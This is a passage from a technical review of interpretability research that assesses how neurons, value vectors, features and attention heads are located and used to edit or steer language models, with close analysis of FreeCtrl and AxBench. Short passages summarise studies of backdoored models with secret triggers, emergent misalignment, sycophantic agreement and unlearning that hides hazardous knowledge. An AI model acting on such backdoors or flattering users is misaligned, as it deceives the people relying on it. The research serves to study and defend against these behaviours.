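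Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number makes it almost impossible to find bell-shaped ones. Suppose a neuron's activations for the numbers 1 to 5 are 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0. It responds most strongly to 3, but its correlation with the number is 0, while a neuron with activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a correlation of 1. With this rule, none of the top 30 neurons in any model was bell-shaped. When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how well a curve with one bend fitted their activations, bell-shaped neurons made up 13 to 43 per cent of the top 30 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. They remained rare or absent in the top 30 of most Qwen models.

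Writing the numbers as words tested whether the bell-shaped neurons respond to quantities or only to digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the responses to "17" and "seventeen" followed similar curves, with an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The number neurons are therefore probably real, and the ranking rule had only hidden some of them.

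Language neurons are a more awkward case. Wu and colleagues used gradient times activation to find the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's predictions in Chinese or in English. They then switched off a small fraction of them and measured the loss on new sentences. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the Chinese neurons raised the average loss by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence but by only 0.5 on an English one. An increase of 10.7 makes the correct tokens typically about 44,000 times less likely.

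Switching off Chinese neurons damaged Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but switching off English neurons damaged English significantly more than Chinese in only five. One might conclude that models keep Chinese in a separate place and spread English throughout the network.

That conclusion changed with the method. In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues also ranked neurons by how much more strongly they fire on one language than on the other. The effect was then significant in seven models for Chinese and seven for English. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, although the counts are equal. We can safely conclude that these models have some neurons that matter more for one language. How cleanly a language can be located depends on whether one looks for neurons that fire on it or neurons that affect it.

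### Readable but unused

A researcher may be able to read a concept from a unit even though the model doesn't use the concept there. Robbani found that attention head 16 in layer 11 of Mistral-7B represents groups of people in roughly the way their survey answers differ. A probe on this head predicted a group's answers 21 to 31 per cent more accurately than the model did when asked. Yet when Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the model's predicted answers changed by less than 2 per cent of their total error.

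Robbani also copied the head's activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. This did not significantly shift the answers in the right direction for any of the three groupings tested. For race and religion, it shifted them in the wrong direction in all 12 pairs of groups. Copying all 32 heads of the layer had a clear effect, but only for the grouping by race and political ideology, one of the groupings that the heads represent least accurately.

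These experiments used only one model and altered one layer at a time, so other layers may carry the same information and compensate for the change. Still, as with the political heads in Vicuna, a good probe score was not enough to choose where to intervene. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that holding a concept's most selective neuron at a high value made the text worse without producing the concept. A direction for Paris, however, did make a story about a morning coffee mention the Eiffel Tower.

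### Finding a fact and changing it

Many researchers have tried to confirm where a model stores a fact by editing the weights there. If changing the weights at some layer makes the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model seems to have stored the original fact at that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the open model GPT-J gets right.

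Each fact was located by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to about 0.46, those layers would have recovered half of the lost probability.

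Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there.

The weak link between where tracing locates a fact and how well editing works there may partly be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where results varied more. Knowing where tracing had located the fact still explained at most an additional 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

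The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing and editing would then test different things. The experiments covered short factual prompts and whole layers in models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they don't directly test single neurons or broad topics.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) challenges the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues more directly, by applying the same method to grammar. In BERT, the method found the same neuron, (9, 1094), for every pair of "these" or "those" with a plural noun. Switching this neuron off made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" that were not used in the search.

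But it also made "scattered" less likely. That word isn't plural, though it usually comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track both the grammatical rule and which words occur together. Switching off the located neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 2 to 48 per cent for edits to knowledge neurons.

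ROME changed answers much more reliably, but the new answer depended on how the prompt was worded. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence started with "Ottawa". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of which tokens to produce, which don't amount to knowledge. The failed reversal is stronger evidence for this than the small effect of switching off a few neurons, because other neurons might compensate for the ones switched off.

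Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that even a comparison with random locations can mislead. They used probes to find 16 attention heads for truthfulness among the 1,024 in Alpaca-7B. A simple edit to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often did nothing, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those 16 heads the probes found.

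They then used training to search for the best edit at each location. Editing the random heads worked about as well as editing the located ones, and both came close to fine-tuning all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were just as effective on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the probing. The located heads may have done better at first because the probe and the simple edit relied on the same statistics.

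Comparing located units with random ones is still useful, because there is little evidence for a unit that does no better than random. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compared the neurons located for each of 72 labels with five random sets of the same size. After correction for multiple testing, the located neurons steered the model significantly better than the random sets for 42 labels. Without this comparison, the neurons located for the other 30 labels might also have been accepted as concept neurons.

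Switching attention heads off avoids the problem that Wang and Veitch found because it can only remove what the heads contribute, whereas a trained edit can write new information almost anywhere. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off located heads can remove a targeted capability. This is better evidence that the model needs those heads for that capability, provided that its other abilities remain intact.

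### Four controls for the keyword search

Wu and colleagues propose four controls for claims about concept units. A researcher should choose a unit on one set of data and test it on another. Pushes should have comparable sizes. The target direction should favour the target over a similar concept, the direction for that similar concept should do the reverse, and random directions should do neither. Finally, the result should beat a search for something meaningless, with a confidence interval to show how certain it is. They designed the controls for steering, but the controls also make a useful checklist for FreeCtrl's keyword search:

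| Control | What FreeCtrl's tests include | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Classifiers from earlier work judge the steered text | A test of each position on words the search didn't use |
| Comparable pushes | The same coefficient, 50, for every vector | Pushes scaled to the residual stream |
| Specificity | A relevance filter for keywords | A control word, a control vector and random vectors for each position |
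| Comparison with chance | Unsteered text from LLaMA2-7B, and random scores in place of the monitor | Random vectors, shuffled keywords and confidence intervals |

The classifiers provide a fairly independent test of the control centre as a whole, but not of a single position such as (14, 1078). Feng and colleagues also don't describe any separate data for choosing FreeCtrl's settings, and how settings are chosen can greatly affect the results. When Wu and colleagues fixed the layer and strength by hand, between 25 and 88 per cent of concepts passed their tests, depending on which of five Qwen3 models they used. When they chose both settings on separate concepts, 71 to 100 per cent passed.

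A coefficient of 50 gives a long value vector a larger push than a short one. Wu and colleagues scale every direction to the same length and make the push a fixed fraction of the stream's length. When they skipped this scaling, used a fixed layer, and measured success more simply, steering seemed to become more effective as Qwen3 models got larger. Correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend. Differences in vector length probably matter little for FreeCtrl's search, because a push that overwhelms the stream has nearly the same effect at any size. They matter more at lower coefficients. At a coefficient of 5, FreeCtrl's sports vectors, unlike its politics vectors, produced a fluent sentence about soccer.

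A located unit may not be specific to its concept. FreeCtrl ranks vectors by the keyword's probability alone, so "Japan" and "Singapore" ended up with the same vector. Ranking vectors by the difference between the two words' scores would find vectors that distinguish them.

FreeCtrl's comparisons with chance don't test whether its choice of vectors matters. Replacing the monitor's scores with random ones lowered the average topic score from 96.5 to 88.0 per cent, but the steering vectors in the control centre stayed the same. Unsteered text is a useful baseline, especially for technology, where LLaMA2-7B scored 83.9 per cent without FreeCtrl and 98.7 per cent with it. Steering with an equal number of random vectors, or with the vectors for another topic, would show whether the particular vectors matter.

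We can estimate what the keyword search would find if GPT-2 medium's value vectors were random. Suppose that every vector's score for every token is an independent random number. The best of $N$ = 98,304 vectors for "football" would then have "football" at the top of its own list whenever its score beats those of the other tokens in the vocabulary of $V$ = 50,257. The probability of this is

$$\frac{N}{N+V-1} \approx 66\%$$

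Even the thirtieth-best vector would have "football" in about sixteenth place, so keeping only vectors with the keyword among their top 30 tokens would remove almost none of the random ones.

Counting related words is a much better test. With 250 sports keywords, a random vector chosen for "football" would have on average about 0.14 other sports keywords in its top 30, and would have three or more about once in 2,000 cases. If a control centre contained 7,500 random vectors, three or four would pass a threshold of three. The count should treat "football" and "Football" as one word, since their vectors are similar.

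## Can a located unit control what the model writes?

Sets of located value vectors can steer a model towards a topic. In FreeCtrl's main test, they did so about as reliably as the best method that had learned the topics from labelled text. There is less evidence that single units can control what a model writes, and it is more mixed. In both cases, much of the difficulty is in choosing how strongly to intervene.

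Feng and colleagues call this the high-maintenance problem. They gave GPT-2 medium the opening "This essay discusses" and set its politics vectors to different coefficients. A coefficient of 1 produced a continuation unrelated to politics, 3 produced one about political philosophy, and 5 produced the garbled sentence about states described earlier. But 5 worked well for the sports vectors. One example at each setting isn't enough to find the best coefficient for either topic, but a single fixed value is unlikely to suit both.

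### The control loop

FreeCtrl therefore sets the coefficient again after every token. It first measures how close the text is to the target topic. For each token so far, it finds the most similar keyword for topic $a$, and then it averages these similarities:

$$\rho_a = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \max_{z}\, r(s_j, z)$$

Here $l$ is the number of tokens including the prompt, $s_j$ is the $j$-th token, $z$ runs over the topic's keywords, and $r$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors that the model uses for tokens at its input. As in the keyword filter, FreeCtrl divides the result by the average for the other topics:

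$$\mu_a = \frac{\rho_a}{\text{average of } \rho_b \text{ over the other topics}}$$

If a text has a closeness of 0.50 to sports and an average of 0.45 to politics, business and technology, its sports score is 1.11. FreeCtrl also computes the score of the last token on its own and uses the higher of the two, $\hat\mu$. It compares this with a threshold $\mu^*$, which is 1.15 when it controls a single topic, and sets the coefficient $\omega$ for the next token:

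$$\omega = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\lambda}{1 + \exp(-(\mu^* - \hat\mu)\, l)} & \text{if } \hat\mu < \mu^* \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The maximum coefficient, $\lambda$, is 1.5 for a single topic. If the text has five tokens and $\hat\mu$ is 0.95, the coefficient is about 1.1 and applies to every vector in the sports control centre. If the model then writes "soccer", that token alone might have a score of 2. The coefficient drops to 0 for the next token, even if the text as a whole is still below the threshold, so the model can continue with an ordinary word.

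The rule mostly turns the push on or off, with limited variation in its strength. Just below the threshold, the fraction is already about half of $\lambda$, so the coefficient for a topic is either 0 or between 0.75 and 1.5. For a given score, the printed formula makes the push weaker at the start of a text, although Feng and colleagues write that including the length makes it stronger there. With $\hat\mu$ at 0.95, the coefficient rises from 1.10 after five tokens to 1.47 after twenty. The push may still weaken over time, because a text that has reached its topic gets a coefficient of 0.

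Once the text is finished, FreeCtrl scores it one last time and discards it if the score isn't above the threshold. To control several attributes, such as politics and positive sentiment, it computes a coefficient for each and activates only the control centre with the highest coefficient at each token.

### The test on GPT-2 medium

Feng and colleagues used 35 neutral prompts, such as "In summary", and generated five continuations of each prompt for each topic. This gave 175 texts per topic, or 700 in total. Classifiers from earlier work judged whether each text was on topic. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so a lower value usually means more fluent writing.

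| Method | Trained on labelled text | Politics | Sports | Average of four topics | Perplexity, all attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeCtrl | No | 93.7% | 96.1% | 96.5% | 27.2 |
| PriorControl | Yes | 95.5% | 99.3% | 95.9% | 54.3 |
| GeDi | Yes | 84.3% | 92.6% | 90.8% | 134.1 |
| Mix&Match | No | 79.5% | 57.4% | 75.6% | 65.2 |

FreeCtrl's lead over PriorControl is 0.6 percentage points, or about four texts out of 700, which could easily be luck. PriorControl did better on politics and sports, and FreeCtrl's lead comes mainly from business (96.5 against 90.2 per cent). Matching PriorControl is still a good result for a method that needs only a list of keywords, since PriorControl learned its topics from a large collection of labelled news articles. FreeCtrl's lead over Mix&Match, the other method without training, is far too large to be luck.

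Human ratings make the difference in perplexity look less important. Three annotators gave FreeCtrl 4.1 out of 5 for quality and PriorControl 4.2. For relevance to the topic or sentiment, they gave FreeCtrl 4.5 and PriorControl 4.3. The annotators didn't agree closely (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so neither difference means much. FreeCtrl's low perplexity may partly reflect repetition, because its texts contained a smaller share of distinct words. When Feng and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, the texts became more varied than PriorControl's. Topic accuracy hardly changed, at 96.1 per cent, but perplexity rose to 39.3.

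FreeCtrl's advantage was clearer when it controlled topic, sentiment and toxicity together. It got the sentiment right in 95.7 per cent of texts and the topic in 89.7 per cent, compared with 88.0 and 87.4 per cent for PriorControl.

### Which parts of FreeCtrl matter

Feng and colleagues also tested versions of FreeCtrl with one part removed or replaced:

| Version | Politics | Sports | Average of four topics | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
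|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.7% | 96.1% | 96.5% | 28.9 | 61.3% |
| No filter | 89.7% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 26.4 | 59.4% |
| Coefficient fixed at 1.5 | 88.5% | 90.3% | 93.4% | 39.9 | 46.2% |
| Coefficient fixed at 0.5 | 74.9% | 79.2% | 81.0% | 15.7 | 59.2% |
| Random scores | 86.1% | 83.2% | 88.0% | 31.1 | 51.7% |

The filter cuts the share of off-topic texts from 7.9 to 3.5 per cent. Without it, FreeCtrl is almost four points behind PriorControl. Nothing in the paper suggests that PriorControl's texts were filtered in a similar way. Discarding weak texts would probably help any method, so a fair comparison would filter the texts from both methods or from neither.

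Adjusting the coefficient seems to affect the quality of the writing more than the topic. A constant coefficient of 1.5 keeps 93.4 per cent of texts on topic, but the writing becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

The result for a constant 0.5 is odd. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues kept the adjustment and lowered $\lambda$ to 0.5, which capped the coefficient at that value. Accuracy was 94.1 per cent, 13 points higher than with a constant 0.5, although the push was never stronger and was sometimes absent. Perhaps the versions with a fixed coefficient ran without the filter, though Feng and colleagues don't say whether they did. In that case we should compare the constant 1.5 with the version that has no filter, and the constant push was slightly more accurate (93.4 against 92.1 per cent), so adjustment would improve only the writing.

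It is also unclear whether the filter used the random scores. They replaced the scores that set the coefficient, which the filter normally uses too. If the filter used the random scores, it discarded texts at random. The drop from random scores would then be about 4 points, measured against the version without a filter, instead of the 8.5 that the paper reports.

The exact choice of vectors for the control centre doesn't seem to be critical. FreeCtrl's accuracy stayed between 95.4 and 96.5 per cent when it took from 10 to 50 vectors per keyword. With 250 keywords, that is 2,500 to 12,500 vectors before removing duplicates.

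### Would something simpler work as well?

All of these versions steer with the located vectors, so they don't show whether the keyword search found the right ones. A control with random vectors can overturn a result. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Steering along a direction that a published method uses to detect backdoors worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

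For GPT-2, Feng and colleagues also don't report how often the model writes about each topic without steering. They do for LLaMA2-7B:

| Topic | Without steering | With FreeCtrl |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 24.7% | 81.5% |
| Sports | 12.1% | 83.6% |
| Business | 23.9% | 79.2% |
| Technology | 83.9% | 98.7% |

The very large effect on sports is good evidence that the method as a whole works on a second model. But the shares without steering add up to about 145 per cent, so the classifiers must assign some texts to more than one topic. The technology classifier seems to label most ordinary text as technology, which may also explain why every method I would call weak in the first table still did well on that topic.

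 Mix&Match, for example, scored 99.3 per cent on technology but only 57.4 per cent on sports.

These figures also suggest that anyone who can recognise a political text could get one without steering, by letting the model write several texts and keeping a political one. With LLaMA2-7B, this would take about four attempts on average for politics and eight for sports. FreeCtrl also discards texts, and on GPT-2 it took 9.8 seconds per accepted text, compared with 20 for Mix&Match.

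Another option is to raise the scores of the keywords directly, without touching any value vector. If sports keywords have a combined probability of 2 per cent, adding 3 to each of their scores multiplies their weight by $e^3 \approx 20$ and raises the combined probability to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 20.1}{0.98 + 0.02 \times 20.1} \approx 29\%$$

Roughly speaking, an earlier method, K2T, raises the score of each word in the vocabulary according to its similarity to the keywords. Feng and colleagues discuss K2T but don't test it. If K2T did as well as FreeCtrl with the same filter, FreeCtrl's results would mainly show that a few sports words are enough to keep a text on sports. Value vectors might have an advantage because later layers can still adapt the rest of the sentence, but we would need a direct comparison to know.

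One can also build a steering vector from keywords without locating a neuron. The J-lens scores a token $w$ for a vector $v$ with $e_w \cdot J_\ell v$. For vectors of a given length, this score is highest when $v$ points along $J_\ell^{\top} e_w$, so that direction can be used as a steering vector for the word. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, applied this idea to Qwen3-1.7B. Vectors built from a few words worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing everything in capitals, but were unreliable for behaviours that are hard to express in single words. FreeCtrl may have the same limitation, since it also starts from keywords. Words such as "football" and "coach" describe much of the topic of sports, but no list of words describes a balanced discussion of immigration.

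### Learning the coefficients

*LLM Braces* (Shen and Huang, 2025) also changes the coefficients of value vectors, but it learns how much to change them. It computes a relevance score for each value vector and uses the score to strengthen or weaken the vector's contribution. The score can measure relevance to the input, which improves the model's predictions, or to a target style such as positive sentiment. Shen and Huang report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and that it succeeded in controlling sentiment and reducing toxicity.

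Unlike FreeCtrl, their method requires training, although it has up to 75 per cent fewer trainable parameters than LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. They also do not claim that a given position stands for a given word. The results support the view that value vectors are useful for controlling what a model writes, but they are not evidence for FreeCtrl's list of positions.

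A trained direction can replace the value vectors. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a vector for each concept, such as toxicity or a topic, and then add or remove it while the model writes. They choose the layers and the strength separately for each text, so replacing neurons with directions doesn't remove the tuning problem that FreeCtrl's loop addresses.

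### When one neuron fails and another works

When Wu and colleagues held a concept's most selective neuron at a high value, the model's text got worse and the concept did not appear in it, while steering with directions worked. Shone and Dunlap seem to contradict this, reporting that the value vectors of well-chosen neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

The two interventions are almost the same operation. Holding a neuron's coefficient at $c$ when it would normally be $m$ adds $(c - m)v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is the neuron's value vector, and steering with that vector adds some multiple of $v$. The more important difference is how the researchers chose the neurons. Wu and colleagues chose the neuron that best separated text about the concept from other text. Shone and Dunlap used the passages that activate a neuron, its written description and a J-lens reading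 of what it writes. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picked the neurons without labelled examples.

For example, neuron A in the first section fires on sports text but promotes "rain". A search for the most selective sports neuron would pick it, and holding its coefficient at 5 would make the model write "rain" throughout a match report. A search that also considered which words each neuron promotes could find neuron B instead, which promotes "coach".

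In a gated model, a neuron can also promote its concept when its coefficient is negative. The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does this, so holding its coefficient at a high positive value would suppress the name. Someone steering with the neuron's value vector can subtract the vector to promote the name.

In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons compared better with trained tools at steering a model than at detecting harmful text. As detectors, the chosen neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

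### Why many weak vectors can make a strong push

A set of value vectors can steer well even if each one has little to do with the concept. Suppose every vector has length 1 and a cosine of only 0.1 with the sports direction, and the rest of each vector is unrelated to the rest of the others. In the sum of $n$ such vectors, the sports parts add up to $0.1n$, while the unrelated parts partly cancel and reach a length of only about $\sqrt{0.99n}$. The cosine between the sum and the sports direction is therefore about

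$$\frac{0.1n}{\sqrt{0.01n^2 + 0.99n}}$$

This is 0.1 for one vector, 0.30 for 10, 0.71 for 100 and 0.95 for 1,000. A strong push with one vector would mostly add things unrelated to sports, while a push with 1,000 would add almost nothing but sports. Real value vectors may share something other than sports, such as a tendency to promote nouns, and that would add up too.

This probably explains much of FreeCtrl's success. FreeCtrl gives every vector in the control centre the same coefficient, so in each layer it adds $\omega$ times the sum of the control centre's vectors in that layer. That sum doesn't depend on the text. The control centre acts as a fixed direction in each layer, built from neurons but not dependent on what any one of them means. FreeCtrl's results are therefore compatible with the failure of single neurons in Wu and colleagues' test.

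Pushing a single neuron hard enough to change the text often makes it incoherent. The *Neuron Persona Library* retried with a weaker push whenever a reply was incoherent, and needed 1,891,603 replies to cover 884,736 combinations of neuron and direction. Each combination got at most three retries, so at least 38 per cent of the first pushes must have produced incoherent replies.

### Steering with learned features

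If learned features isolate concepts better than single neurons do, they should also give better control over what the model writes. Anthropic's *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using features to amplify or reduce social and political biases. Arad and colleagues cite it as evidence that steering becomes less consistent and reliable when researchers choose features by the text that activates them.

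Harabor and colleagues found that testing a steered model only with multiple-choice questions can miss side effects on its written answers. The model may still choose the correct option when it can no longer write a good paragraph.

*AxBench* (2025) compared learned features with other ways of steering on two Gemma-2 models. A language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method can't score well by only repeating a word such as "football". Arad and colleagues later repeated the test for features on Gemma-2-9B but kept only those with a high output score, the measure described in the first section of how a feature affects what the model writes. The columns are for concepts from two layers.

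| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Learned features, *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Learned features, Arad and colleagues, all | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Learned features, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

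When Arad and colleagues chose features by their effect, the score rose by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31, compared with their own scores without selection. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that figure compares their best result with the original *AxBench* scores. Their scores without selection were already higher than the original ones, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent.

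Selection also makes the test easier, because it removes concepts along with their features. In tests on randomly chosen features, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them. If the only football feature has a low output score, the method gives the user no way to steer towards football, while the other methods in the table have to handle every concept. The experiment is good evidence that output scores predict which features will steer well, but weaker evidence that features can compete with trained methods on a concept the user chooses.

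Some features with a high output score still steer badly. One feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B activates on "contact" and has the same word at the top of its vocabulary projection. When Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model kept writing "lenses", a word that often follows "contact". They found this pattern more generally in features with high input and output scores, and suggest that such features may be less suitable for steering.

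Labelled examples can help find better features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used them to select and label features and came close to LoRA's score on *AxBench*. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour do not always steer best. Other features that point in a similar direction to a trained probe often steer about as well, which fits the tendency of features to split, so including them can help.

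Steering with features still works less well than prompting, which *AxBench* found to be the best steering method, ahead of fine-tuning. FreeCtrl addressed a real need because GPT-2 medium can't reliably follow an instruction such as "write about sports". A current chat model can, so prompting is the better choice for an engineer who only wants text about sports.

Choosing the strength is as much of a problem when steering with features as it was for FreeCtrl. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict from an autoencoder's weights alone how strongly each feature must be pushed to produce a fixed effect. The best predictor was how closely other features' vectors surround the feature's own. Its rank correlation with the required strength was at most about 0.55 in absolute value, which is enough to screen features but not to set a coefficient. On Qwen3-8B,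 the method predicted which features would respond at all, but not how strong a push the responsive ones needed. Predictions also got worse in late layers, where the necessary push was often stronger than any that Khan and colleagues tried. Changing the strength can also change what a vector does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

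## Does a unit keep its meaning when the model or setting changes?

Turning up a control should give more of the same effect, but Hewitt's four-task vector doesn't work this way. A located unit might also stop working as expected when an engineer moves it to another layer, fine-tunes the model or switches to a newer model. Researchers have studied all of these changes, though rarely with units for politics or sports.

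### Strength

Much work on steering assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction. Hewitt tests two parts of the hypothesis as Chris Olah of Anthropic described it in 2024. The first is that a longer vector represents more of the concept, or more confidence that it is present. The second is that adding two vectors combines their concepts, so a vector for feedback plus one for informal writing would represent informal feedback.

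In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a vector $v$ so that adding $\alpha_i v$ steers a model towards only the $i$-th of four tasks. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment, even when the prompt asks about a weekly visit to the corner shop. The training makes the desired answers more likely and penalizes large changes to the model's predictions. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

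Such results are possible because later layers don't have to respond in proportion to a push. Suppose three neurons in a later layer fire when the push along $v$ exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and their value vectors are $w$, $-2w$ and $w$. With a push of $\alpha v$, they add $g(\alpha)\,w$ to the stream, where

$$g(\alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 3)$$

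This is 0 for a push of 1, 1 for a push of 2, and 0 again for a push of 3 or more, so the model writes about whatever $w$ promotes only when the push is close to 2. Three more neurons, with thresholds of 4, 5 and 6, could promote something else at a push of 5. A real model probably does this less neatly, but training only has to find one vector that activates suitable neurons at each strength.

The experiments refute the claim that every direction stands for a single concept and that its length measures the amount of that concept. Some directions may still work this way, as Hewitt acknowledges. For instance, FreeCtrl's politics vectors produced garbled text when scaled up too far, but the text didn't switch to another subject.

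One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because they were trained to produce exactly this odd behaviour. A sports direction made by averaging activations on sports text might never show it. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages or learned features more natural, because averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and trained vectors steer better without harming the quality of the text. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters would therefore need a definition of "natural" that excludes these counterexamples, and Hewitt accepts that one may exist.

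I find this reply only partly convincing, because a vector can steer the model well even if the model doesn't use it to process text about sports.

A vector could be defined as natural if ordinary text moves the residual stream along it. One could then check whether ordinary text ever produces all four of Hewitt's strengths. The experiments still give engineers a good reason to test a vector at every strength they plan to use, wherever it came from.

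There is some evidence that more conventional steering vectors don't match a model's concepts either. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used four steering methods to make vectors for 950 concepts at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, then broke the vectors down into sparse autoencoder features. The concept's own feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts, which is not significantly better than chance. But this test also depends on the autoencoders, because a good steering vector would fail if the concept's feature had split into several or had the wrong label.

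A single neuron's meaning may depend on how strongly it activates, even at the levels that ordinary text produces. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that neurons strongly linked to one concept also respond to others, but each concept tends to produce activations in its own range. For example, a neuron might have activations between 2 and 3 on text about courts and between 6 and 8 on text about elections. An engineer could then intervene only when the activation is between 6 and 8. The neuron would still add the same value vector in both cases, just more of it for elections, so the ranges are better evidence of what the neuron detects than of what it adds.

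### Layer

Some earlier studies found that representations seem to change from layer to layer, as though each layer used its own coordinates. If so, a neuron in layer 10 and a neuron in layer 20 could have identical value vectors but mean different things, and a steering vector from one layer might be useless in another.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed set of coordinates. This makes sense because what a neuron adds to the residual stream in layer 10 is still there in layer 20 unless another part of the network cancels it.

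The finding fits well with FreeCtrl's practice of combining vectors from all 24 layers in one control centre. If the layers used unrelated coordinates, their vectors would be less likely to add up to a push towards sports. However, Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron is in a much newer and larger model than GPT-2 medium.

A vector can keep its meaning in another layer and still have less effect there. Kim and colleagues' pushes towards a political leaning did almost nothing in the later layers, and even the strongest pushes Khan and colleagues tried were often too weak there. Moving a neuron's output to another layer also doesn't test what makes the neuron fire. A neuron's key is suited to the stream in its own layer, which contains what earlier layers have worked out about the text. A sports detector from layer 14 might not work in layer 2, for example, because the model may not yet have combined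 the words into a topic.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights. The neuron at (14, 1078) in a fine-tuned model is therefore an altered version of the original model's neuron at that position, and it may well have the same function.

The clearest evidence comes from neurons for named subjects. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* located neurons for 200 subjects in Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the search in the Instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. The top neuron was the same for 190 subjects. For nine of the other ten, it was in a different layer. Barack Obama's neuron, at (2, 10941), was the same in both models, and most variants of his name still led to it.

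The neurons also kept their effects in the Instruct version. Suppressing a subject's neuron still damaged the model's answers about that subject much more than its answers about a control subject, and activating the right neuron still worked better than activating the wrong one. This is strong evidence that ordinary instruction training leaves such neurons in place, but we can't tell from it what happens to neurons for broad topics.

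Shone and Dunlap took models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave and compared each neuron with its counterpart in the base model. Some of the models had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. A third group showed subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait.

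Some researchers conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. For example, a model fine-tuned to mention football whenever it sees a secret trigger would use the football neurons it already had. Steering with these neurons should still work, because their value vectors would promote the same words. Detection would be less reliable, because the neurons would now also fire on the trigger.

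Even training meant to remove knowledge may leave it in the network. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Attention heads can stay in place too, although the size of their effects may change. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied the heads that make Llama-3.1-8B agree with a user's opinion. The base and instruction-tuned models shared seven of their top ten heads in early layers and nine of their top ten in late layers. But the tuned model's top ten early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. An intervention on these heads that worked in the base model might therefore be too strong in the tuned one.

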